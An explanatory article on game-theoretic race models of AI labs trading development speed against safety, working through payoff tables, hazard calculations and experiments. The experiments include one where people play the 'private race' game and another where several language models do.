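# Speed-Safety Race Games as Models of AI Labs

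## What a race game is and why it is applied to AI labs

A race game is a small mathematical model of developers who compete for a prize and can go faster by taking less care. Economists and AI researchers use such models to study how much care companies building advanced AI will take if each looks after its own interest, and what would lead them to take more. A typical model has two companies, two possible actions and a few numbers, so a reader can work out by hand what each company will do.

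### The labs and the prize

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lists three uses for compute: serving customers, capability research (training stronger models) and safety research (making models less likely to cause harm). All three draw on the same chips, so a lab that gives more to safety has less for the rest. Testing also takes time, and a lab that delays a release for more of it risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second International AI Safety Report.

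How much that loss matters depends on how large the advantage of being first is. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give the usual reasons to expect one. A leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, its customers may find it costly to switch products, and it gets access to scarce chips, data and researchers first. But followers can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from its experience of the market, and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues accept that these benefits may outweigh those of being first, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Race games make the same assumption when they include a prize, which is the extra amount a developer gains by finishing ahead of its rivals.

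The contest is close. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index of model capabilities, with 58 points. One day later, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that a Google model, then open only to selected users, led with 59. Three weeks after that, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Google's newest model, its fourth in seven weeks, third behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

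AI labs are competing for large revenues. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic began the year smaller than OpenAI but had overtaken it by the summer. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast, and its sources blamed a muted reception for the GPT-6.2 model. According to Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026), a Chinese business article that relays the report, OpenAI was also about $9 billion short on a $20 billion funding round. Its revenue had still grown since August, however. These figures suggest that the leader takes a larger share of the revenue rather than all of it, as it would in the "winner-take-all" contest to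 which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likens AI development.

The race also does not need a finish line. Askell and colleagues allow that it may be perpetual, with companies hurrying to stay ahead of each other. Even then, companies have an incentive to hurry, especially while the gaps between them are small.

### Two labs, two choices

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide once whether to take care or cut corners, without first seeing the other's decision. The numbers in the table are invented and could represent billions of dollars of profit. A's number comes first in each cell.

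| | B takes care | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A cuts corners | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

The labs are the players, and the numbers are their payoffs. A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. Here a strategy is one of the two actions, but in a game with many rounds it could be a rule, such as taking care until the rival cuts corners.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B takes care, A gets 6 by taking care and 8 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 by taking care and 3 by cutting corners. Cutting corners is A's best response whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs cut corners and each gets 3.

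That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither lab gains by changing its own strategy alone. A lab that switched to taking care would drop from 3 to 1. Both labs would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 6, but that cell is not an equilibrium because either lab could gain 2 by switching strategy alone.

The usual model of an AI race is the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues describe how labs might end up in one. One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which lowers its rivals' chances of finishing well and gives them a reason to cut their own. Once every company has done this, they are in much the same order as before, but their systems are riskier.

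The race becomes a different game if customers desert a lab that cuts corners while its rival offers a careful alternative, so that the payoff of 8 falls to 5. A then does best by taking care if B takes care (6 against 5) and by cutting corners if B cuts corners (3 against 1). The game now has no dominant strategy and two equilibria, one in which both labs take care and one in which both cut corners. This is a coordination game known as the stag hunt.

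A lab's choice in a coordination game depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B taking care. Taking care is worth 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and cutting corners is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*). The first is larger when *p* is above two thirds, so a lab will take care only if it is fairly confident that its rival will too, even though both labs want the same outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 5*p* + 1 for taking care and 5*p* + 3 for cutting corners, so cutting corners is worth more to A whatever the value of *p*.

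Askell and colleagues use the general form of this inequality to find what makes cooperation more likely. One factor is trust. The other four correspond to the cells of the table: a higher payoff when both labs take care, a smaller loss for a lab that is careful alone, a smaller gain for a lab that is careless alone, and a worse result when both are careless. Liability law and safety regulation change these payoffs. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

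Researchers disagree about which game the labs are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the use of the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) endangers the racer too, may be less rewarding than it looks, and makes the other side more likely to race. If so, racing is not in a player's own interest, and the payoffs in the dilemma are wrong.

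A third possibility, the Deadlock, gets less attention. If the 3s in the table are replaced with 7s, cutting corners is still dominant, but the labs now prefer both cutting corners to mutual care, since each gets 7 instead of 6, so they have no dilemma to solve. A single round of the private race, the game at the centre of the next two sections, is a Deadlock.

### Who bears the risk

The payoffs in such a table cover only the labs, but a lab's choices can also harm people who are not players. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on someone other than the person or company that chose the action. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered the people who had bought the cars, who could sue or buy from another company in future. It also endangered pedestrians and other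 drivers who had bought nothing from Volkswagen. A company has less reason to spend money on protecting people who are not its customers.

A risk taken by an AI lab can affect the lab itself, its rivals, and outsiders, and it helps to consider these groups separately. We can return to the original table and assume that each time a lab cuts corners, it causes an extra loss of 3.

If a lab that cuts corners bears the loss itself, its payoff falls from 8 to 5 against a careful rival and from 3 to 0 against a careless one. Taking care yields 6 and 1 respectively, so both labs take care and the dilemma disappears.

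If the loss falls on the rival, neither lab has any new reason to be careful. A cannot undo the damage that B's carelessness does to it, and A still gains 2 by being careless itself. Both cut corners and end up with 0, whereas a binding agreement to be careful would now bring them 6 each.

If the loss falls on outsiders, both labs again cut corners. Each keeps its 3, and the outsiders lose 6 in total. An agreement to take care might still help the outsiders, but only because each lab happens to get more when both take care (6) than when both cut corners (3). In the Deadlock version, the labs would not want this agreement, however much the outsiders lost.

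A large enough catastrophe would harm the lab that caused it, its rivals and the public, but the lab counts only its own losses. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any lab destroys what every lab stood to gain. Each lab gets the benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The labs' payoffs in that model exclude losses to the public, so even the pace best for all the labs jointly may be faster than the pace best for everyone.

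In these models, the hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, per month or other unit of time, if it has not occurred yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, the hazard stays at 1 percent a month for twelve months, so *H* is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already occurred.

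Slower work is therefore not automatically safer. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a month, a project that takes two years instead of one carries a total risk of about 21 percent, nearly double. A lab that takes twice as long has to halve its average hazard to keep the total risk the same. The case for going slowly depends on what happens in the extra time. Gan assumes that safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model, and in his illustrative calibration a year of it cuts later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If the effect were much weaker, delay would increase the danger.

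### Where the models come from, and what they leave out

Race games grew out of models that economists built in the late 1970s and the 1980s to study patent races. In those models, firms spent money on research to reach an invention first, and the cost of hurrying was mostly financial. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman at Oxford modelled teams racing to build AI, where a team could go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. From 2019 on, The Anh Han and co-workers developed evolutionary versions, in which developers copy strategies that have earned others more instead of calculating an equilibrium, and the modeller watches which strategies spread.

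The private race comes from this last line of work. In a private race, any loss from unsafe work falls only on the developer that did it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play one. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, then gave the same game to language models. They write that it covers only a private trade-off between speed and safety, and they name five things it does not model.

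| Left out | What the private race has instead |
|---|---|
| The full structure of frontier labs | Each lab is a single player with a single set of payoffs |
| Collective harm | Unsafe work endangers only the winnings of the lab that did it |
| Regulation | No outside body sets limits or penalties |
| Communication | Players see each other's past moves but make no promises or agreements |
| Uncertainty about real capabilities | Both players know exactly how far each has got |

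These omissions are deliberate. Pham and colleagues call the game idealised and write that "its value is control". Fernández Domingos and Han, for instance, kept the rules of competition fixed and varied only the size of the private risk. If their players had also been able to bargain, or if a regulator had stepped in halfway, the researchers could not have determined what caused a change in behaviour.

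Leaving something out of a model matters only if adding it back would change what the model predicts. In the table of two labs, cutting corners gains a lab 2, whatever its rival does. Suppose that in reality a regulator fines careless labs 1. Cutting corners still gains a lab 1, so a model without the regulator correctly predicts that both labs will cut corners. If the fine is 3, cutting corners leaves a lab worse off by 1, so both labs will be careful and the model's prediction is wrong.

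A model without outsiders would also badly misjudge harm even if it predicted behaviour correctly, because when the loss of 3 fell on outsiders, the labs acted exactly as before but the outcome was much worse. Assessing each of the five omissions therefore requires finding out whether including it changes what the labs do or how much damage follows, and whether there is evidence from actual frontier labs that the effect is large enough to matter.

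## The private race, worked through

The private race of Fernández Domingos and Han has two players, each representing a company developing a technology. In every round both choose Safe or Unsafe, and neither sees the other's choice until both have chosen. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. Each round also pays both players at once. Player A's amount comes first in each cell.

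| | B plays Safe | B plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

These amounts describe a small market in which the two players split a total income of 4 each round in proportion to their speed, and a Safe player pays 1 for safety. Two Safe players get 2 each and keep 1 each after paying for safety. An Unsafe player is 1.5 times as fast as a Safe one, so when the two meet, the Unsafe player gets 1.5/2.5 of the income, or 2.4, and the Safe player gets 1.6 and keeps 0.6. Two Unsafe players keep 2 each. Whatever the rival does, playing Unsafe instead of Safe adds 1.4 to a player's own income for the round and takes 0.4 from the rival's. A single round is a Deadlock because both players earn more when both are Unsafe than when both are Safe.

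The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the players never know that they are in the last round. The average length is nine rounds. When the race ends, the player with more steps wins a prize of 100, or each gets 50 if they are level. The prize is much larger than the round income, since two players who are Safe for nine rounds collect only 9 each before the prize.

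Unsafe play builds up the chance of a setback, which wipes out everything a player has earned, round income included. If a player chose Unsafe in *n* of *T* rounds, its chance of a setback is

*q* = *p*max × *n*/*T*,

where *p*max is the maximum risk, set at 10, 60 or 90 percent for the whole race. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player that was Unsafe in three rounds out of nine has a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

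Only a player that wins or ties faces this draw. A player that finishes behind keeps its round income, however many times it chose Unsafe. Pham and colleagues write that this asymmetry makes Unsafe play a gamble instead of a speed advantage without risk, but this is true only for the player ahead. The player behind gets an extra 1.4 from each Unsafe round, and its accumulated risk never matters unless it catches up. The exemption also means that, when the maximum risk is high enough, a player can gain by losing on purpose. It does not obviously apply to real technology, since an accident in development could hit the runner-up as easily as the leader.

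### Always Safe and always Unsafe

The simplest strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe, ignore what the rival does. Over nine rounds, two always-Safe players each earn 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59 with no risk. Two always-Unsafe players each earn 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, but they keep this 68 only if they avoid a setback. An always-Unsafe player beats an always-Safe one and earns 121.6 before accounting for the risk of a setback, while the Safe player earns 0.6 per round, or 5.4 in total. The table gives the expected earnings at each maximum risk.

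| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe, each | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe, each | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe is the better reply to either strategy, and two Unsafe players end up with slightly higher payoffs than two Safe ones, so the whole race is still a Deadlock, like each of its rounds.

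Two Safe players earn 59 each and two Unsafe players earn 68(1 − *p*max) each, so both do better if both are Safe once the risk exceeds 13.2 percent. Between 13.2 and 51.5 percent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player can still gain by being Unsafe against a Safe rival. At a risk of 30 percent, two Safe players earn 59 each, two Unsafe players earn 47.6 each, and an Unsafe player facing a Safe rival earns 85.1. None of the three risk levels in the experiment falls in this range.

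At 60 percent the game has become a stag hunt. A player facing a Safe rival does better to be Safe (59 against 48.6), and a player facing an Unsafe rival does better to be Unsafe (27.2 against 5.4), so both playing Safe and both playing Unsafe are equilibria. Two Unsafe players each get less than half of what they would get if both were Safe, but neither can do better by switching alone. Playing Safe is worth the risk only if a player believes its rival is at least 68 percent likely to be Safe.

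Two always-Unsafe players are still in equilibrium at 90 percent, but only just, because a player who switched would get 5.4 instead of 6.8. A 3 percent chance that the rival is Safe is now enough to make Safe the better choice. Safe becomes dominant only above 92.1 percent. Raising this one number takes the private race through all the games that the two-lab table produced.

### Players who copy their rival

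A player that sees its rival's past moves can respond to them. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the rival's previous move. Conditionally Safe opens with Safe, and Conditionally Antisocial Safe opens with Unsafe, so "Safe opener" and "Unsafe opener" are easier names to remember. Both are versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that researchers often find when people play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

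Once a player can open Unsafe and then copy its rival, two players who are always Safe are no longer in equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an always-Safe rival, the Unsafe opener plays Unsafe in the first round and Safe from then on, and finishes half a step ahead. In a nine-round race it is Unsafe for one ninth of the time, so even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, its own risk is only 10 percent. It expects to earn 99.4, compared with 59 if it were Safe throughout. Risk grows in proportion to Unsafe play, but the prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end, so a single Unsafe round is enough to win all of it instead of half.

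A Safe opener is harder to exploit because it responds to an Unsafe move by playing Unsafe in the next round. When it meets an Unsafe opener, the two alternate, with the Unsafe opener playing Unsafe in odd rounds and Safe in even rounds while the Safe opener does the opposite. The Unsafe opener is half a step ahead and wins if the race stops after an odd number of rounds, but the two are level after an even number. Because the payoffs depend on when the race stops, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated 10,000 races for each pairing of this kind. Averaging over the possible lengths by hand gives the following.

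| Expected earnings | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opener against a Safe opener | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe opener against a Safe opener | 86.8 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
| Safe opener against an Unsafe opener | 33.8 | 26.6 | 22.4 |
| Unsafe opener against an Unsafe opener | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Opening Unsafe earns more against both kinds of rival at 10 and 60 percent, while opening Safe earns more against both at 90 percent. The margins at 60 percent are thin, 2.6 in one case and 0.6 in the other, so a small change in the rules could reverse the prediction there.

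The effect of a 90 percent setback risk is clearest against a rival that always plays Unsafe. The Safe opener earns 0.6 in the first round, when it alone plays Safe, then copies its rival and earns 2 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 16.6. It finishes with 13 steps to its rival's 13.5, so it gets no prize and faces no setback. The rival wins with 118.4 but has a 90 percent chance of losing it, so its expected payoff is 11.8, less than the loser's. Had the Safe opener played Unsafe from the start, the two would have tied and both faced the draw, with an expected payoff of 6.8 each. The exemption for losers protects the Safe opener, even though it played Unsafe in eight of the nine rounds, because it fell half a step behind in the first.

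To find out which of the four strategies would become common, Fernández Domingos and Han run an evolutionary model of 100 players who copy one another. If strategy X earns *f*X and strategy Y earns *f*Y, a player using Y who compares earnings with a player using X switches to X with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*X − *f*Y))).

The number β controls how strongly players respond to differences in payoff. At β = 2, the main setting, players copy a strategy 88 percent of the time if it earns 1 more than their own. At β = 0, they copy it half the time, whatever it earns. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so no strategy disappears for good.

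Always Unsafe is the most common strategy in this population below a maximum risk of about 20 percent. Unsafe openers are the most common between 20 and 60 percent, and Safe openers above that. The change at 20 percent barely affects how players act, because two Unsafe openers, or an Unsafe opener and an always-Unsafe player, choose Unsafe in every round. The two strategies differ only against someone who opens Safe. At 60 percent risk, an Unsafe opener earns 61.6 against a Safe opener, while an always-Unsafe player earns 47.4 because it takes far more risk than it needs to. Pham and colleagues report that Unsafe makes up 99.2 percent of choices at the lowest risk, 98.0 percent at the middle one and 1.9 percent at the highest. These shares are the benchmark for the behaviour of people and language models in the same game.

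The benchmark result, that Safe openers are the only equilibrium at 90 percent, holds only if players must choose from the list of four strategies. A more patient strategy beats Safe openers. Against a Safe opener, the patient player plays Safe for four rounds, Unsafe in the fifth, and Safe afterwards. There is a 20 percent chance that the race ends right after the fifth round, in which case the patient player wins outright with a setback risk of only 18 percent. If the race goes on, the rival copies the Unsafe move in the sixth round and catches up. The patient player expects about 61.3, compared with 59 from always playing Safe. Mutual safety at 90 percent is therefore less secure than the benchmark suggests, because a player can gain by waiting to play Unsafe until the first round in which the race can end.

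### An earlier race with a finish line

The private race derives from an earlier model in which speed had a different effect. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) describes a race towards a finish line *W* development steps away. A Safe developer takes *W* rounds to reach it, while an Unsafe developer is *s* times as fast and takes *W*/*s*. Developers can always be Safe, always be Unsafe, or start Safe and then copy their opponent. An always-Unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*r. The model also includes a regulator that sometimes detects unsafe work.

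The results are simplest when the prize *B* is so large that round income hardly counts. Two Safe developers share the prize after *W* rounds, which is *B*/2*W* each per round. Two Unsafe developers share it sooner, which is worth *sB*/2*W* per round, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*r. Being Safe together is therefore better for them when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*r), or

*p*r > 1 − 1/*s*.

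Whether Safe development spreads is a separate question. Han and colleagues answer it with a test called risk dominance, which asks which of two strategies earns more against an opponent equally likely to use either. Count in half-prizes. A Safe developer gets one against a Safe rival and none against an Unsafe one. An Unsafe developer gets two against a Safe rival and one against an Unsafe rival, makes them *s* times as valuable by arriving early, and keeps them with probability 1 − *p*r. Safe wins the comparison when 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*r), or

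*p*r > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the speed in the private race, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. They separate three zones.

| Risk of setback | Better for the developers | What spreads | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both Unsafe | Unsafe | Innovation |
| 33% to 78% | Both Safe | Unsafe | Dilemma |
| Above 78% | Both Safe | Safe | Compliance |

"Better" here means higher average earnings for the developers. Han and colleagues conclude that forcing developers to be Safe would reduce welfare in the innovation zone, but the baseline model leaves out losses to anyone else, so the conclusion holds only if the setback is private.

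The game changes within the dilemma zone. A developer facing a Safe rival gains by being Unsafe only while 2*s*(1 − *p*r) is greater than 1, which at this speed means a risk below 67 percent. Between 67 and 78 percent, two Safe developers are in equilibrium because neither gains by switching to Unsafe alone. Unsafe development still spreads in that range because it does better against a mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals. A population that started out Safe could stay Safe, but imitation and random experimentation are more likely to move a population from Safe to Unsafe than back.

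The same test applies to the always-Safe and always-Unsafe payoffs of the newer game. Safe earns 59 + 5.4 against the two kinds of rival and Unsafe earns 189.6(1 − *p*max), so the dilemma runs from 13 to 66 percent. The lower boundary has dropped from 33 percent because Fernández Domingos and Han award the prize when the game stops, no matter how fast anyone went, and speed only determines who gets it. Two Unsafe players therefore save the cost of care but gain nothing from the prize by hurrying, whereas in the earlier model they both reach it sooner. Whether mutual haste has any benefit for AI developers depends on whether racing makes valuable technology arrive sooner or mostly changes who sells it.

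Han and colleagues also studied a race whose finish is so far away that round income matters and the prize does not. With an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no chance of detection, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones up to a risk of 50 percent. But Safe openers outcompete always-Unsafe developers once the risk passes 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are therefore more careful than is good for their own earnings, the reverse of the usual dilemma. The exemption for losers also contributes to this. A Safe opener that meets an Unsafe developer soon copies it and earns the same 2 a round, but it stays behind and so never bears the risk.

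Later papers extend the same baseline. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies it to developers with unequal numbers of connections, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds rewards and sanctions.

### More than two developers

With three or more players, there is no single rival whose move decides the round income. Pham and colleagues use a rule from Han and colleagues that depends only on how many players choose each action. If *k* of *N* players are Safe, their combined speed is *D* = *k* + *s*(*N* − *k*). Each Safe player receives

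*b*/*D* − *c*

and each Unsafe player receives

*sb*/*D*,

where *b* = 4 is the income to be shared, *c* = 1 is the cost of care and *s* = 1.5. With two players this gives back the original table. The steps, the random ending and the setback formula stay the same, and players who tie for the lead split the prize of 100 equally.

| Income per round | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
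|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Safe, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.2 |
| All Unsafe, each | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The only Unsafe player | 2.4 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 1.09 |

The market does not grow when more companies enter, but every careful company still pays the full cost of care. When five companies all play Safe, they lose money in every round, and only the chance of winning the prize makes up for the loss. Adding a competitor therefore also makes safety less affordable. For this reason, Pham and colleagues do not attribute differences between their three-, four- and five-player races to the number of players alone.

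Adding players also makes Unsafe play more attractive because a tie splits the prize among more of them, while an outright winner still gets all of it. Five players who are always Safe tie and get 20 each, or 18.2 after nine rounds of small losses. If one is always Unsafe while the other four stay Safe, it takes the whole 100 unless disaster strikes, for an expected payoff of 43.9 at a maximum risk of 60 percent. With two players, the same switch lowered the payoff from 59 to 48.6. The risk needed to deter one player from switching to Unsafe rises from 51.5 percent with two players to 83 percent with five, so at 60 percent the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma.

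Han and colleagues find a similar shift in their large-prize race. The lower edge of the dilemma zone stays at 1 − 1/*s* for any number of developers, but the upper edge becomes 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. For two developers, *N* × *H* is 3, as before. For five, it is about 11.4, and the dilemma zone runs from 33 to 94 percent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, and a single one can take the prize from all the careful developers.

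### The prize, the rival's move and the risk

In the two-player game, a bigger prize does little to tempt careful players into playing Unsafe. Against a Safe rival, always playing Unsafe would beat always playing Safe up to a maximum risk of 58 percent if there were no prize. With the prize of 100 the limit is 51.5 percent, and with an enormous prize it would be 50 percent. A setback destroys the prize along with everything else, so a larger prize raises both what a reckless player can win and what it can lose.

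The prize matters much more to a player whose rival is already racing, because its main effect in this model is to disadvantage a player who is the only careful one. Without a prize, always Unsafe does better than always Safe against an Unsafe rival only up to a risk of 70 percent. With a prize of 100, that threshold rises to 92 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the prize grows. The odd result in which a player falls behind on purpose also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were above 296, an always-Unsafe player facing another would expect a payoff of more than 16.6 even at 90 percent risk, and would have no reason to fall behind.

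Going Unsafe gains a player an extra 1.4 in a round, whatever the rival does. The rival's choices matter only at the end of the race, when the same nine Unsafe rounds can win a whole prize or half of one, depending on what the other player did. The chance of losing it all is the same in both cases. A player therefore has to guess what its rival will do as well as estimate the risk.

When the maximum risk rises from 10 to 60 percent, the benchmark's share of Unsafe choices falls by little more than one percentage point, even though the expected earnings of two players who race throughout drop from 61.2 to 27.2. Between 60 and 90 percent, Unsafe play almost vanishes. A private risk can therefore become much worse for the developers who take it without making them noticeably more careful, until it is large enough to make winning unattractive.

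## What people and language models do in the private race

The evolutionary benchmark predicts that players will choose Unsafe almost all the time at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent, and almost never at 90 percent. When Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the game for money, they chose Unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time at those three risks. People were more careful than predicted at the two lower risks and less careful at the highest, where winning by Unsafe play is a bad bet.

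### The human experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed a comprehension test five times. The average age was 28, and 44 percent were South African. Participants played in pairs, each as a company racing the other for "technological supremacy". The instructions called the two moves SAFE and UNSAFE and did not mention AI. After every round, players saw both sides' moves, earnings, steps and accumulated risk.

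The sums were small. Participants got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize of 100 was worth £2.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general attitude to risk to predict how often that person played Unsafe, but the data supported neither hypothesis.

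People played Unsafe about equally often at these two risk levels, 55.8 percent of the time at the lower and 56.4 percent at the higher. Yet a winner that was Unsafe in five rounds out of nine has a 33 percent chance of losing everything at the lower level and a 50 percent chance at the higher. To measure attitudes to risk, Fernández Domingos and Han had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a correlation of −0.015.

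The 10 percent risk level was added after the first results differed from the predictions. Unsafe play was about eight points higher there than at the other two levels, and both differences were statistically significant in simple comparisons of the averages (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). But the three levels were run one after another, with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the analysed participants at 10 percent risk and 23 percent at 60 percent risk. The differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude and treat the two members of a pair as linked.

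The benchmark describes which strategies become common after a long period of imitation, but each participant played only one race and could not learn from earlier ones. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring their evolutionary model closer to the human figures only by lowering β, which sets how strongly players respond to earnings, from 2 to 0.01. At that value, a player who compares its strategy with one that earns 50 more switches to it only 62 percent of the time. Because earnings matter so little in this version of the model, its closer fit is weak evidence that people were following its four strategies.

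### The rival's last move and the fear of falling behind

After finding no support for either planned hypothesis, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. It estimates how various circumstances change the odds of an Unsafe move, which are the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe. A coefficient of *x* multiplies these odds by e^*x*.

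The clearest pattern is that players who had just played Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. Their odds of switching were 1.84 times as high (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 percent. People who opened the race with Unsafe also had 24 percent higher odds of playing it later, though this result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

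The relationship between race position and Unsafe play depends on what both players did in the previous round. When both had just played Safe, a player one step ahead had 0.74 times the odds of playing Unsafe compared with a level player, and a player one step behind had 1.34 times the odds (coefficient per step of lead −0.296, p = 0.048). Adding the regression's other coefficients gives the figures for the remaining cases.

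| Moves in the previous round | Odds of Unsafe for each step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | × 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | × 0.93 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | × 1.19 |
| Both Unsafe | × 1.23 |

The estimates are reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when the player who is ahead is more likely to play Unsafe again. The result for two Safe moves is also fragile. Its p-value rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's opening move, and the effect of position is close to zero if the regression estimates a single effect for all cases. The race itself therefore provides only weak evidence that falling behind makes people less careful, but the tournament experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review independently support the idea. In those experiments, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

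The response to the rival's move holds up better, but its size depends on the method. The registered plan called for a regression that lets every pair have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the coefficient falls from 0.607 to 0.282, an odds ratio of 1.33, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Part of the original association therefore comes from some pairs being more Unsafe than others throughout the race. Because pairing was random, partners had little reason to resemble each other at the start, so their similarity probably still reflects influence. That influence may have come from the first few rounds rather than from a fresh reaction to each move.

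These results are all associations, because the rival's moves were not randomly assigned. A rival's Unsafe move in round six may be a response to what the player did in round five. Pairing people with a computer that followed a fixed list of moves would separate the rival's effect on the player from the player's effect on the rival. The patterns also leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict people's next moves from the race so far, and its balanced accuracy, which gives Safe and Unsafe moves equal weight, was 54 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

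Pham and colleagues also report that human winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is about one and a half extra Unsafe moves over nine rounds. The rules guarantee that winners play Unsafe more often, because both players make the same number of moves and each Unsafe move adds an extra half step. The result is compatible with the idea that being behind encourages Unsafe play, since a player who is behind can be more likely to choose Unsafe next and still finish with fewer Unsafe moves in total.

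### Seven language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player game, each against a copy of itself. In every round, the model received the current state of the race, the maximum risk and the previous moves, and replied with Safe or Unsafe. Separate software kept score.

People played Unsafe 56 percent of the time over the first five rounds. Four models played it less often: GPT-5-nano (17 percent), Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent), Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) and GPT-5.4-nano (54 percent). The three Gemini models played it more often, from 73 percent to 83 percent, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite the highest. The models also responded very differently to risk, which these averages don't show. The next table gives the Unsafe share at each maximum risk for the benchmark, for people (excluding their first round) and for the five models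 with published figures at each level.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary benchmark | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

The Gemini models played more cautiously as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models' play barely changed. GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human figures at all three risk levels, but it plays differently from people. The rival's last move is by far the best predictor of what people do next, but it hardly helps predict GPT-5.4-nano's next move.

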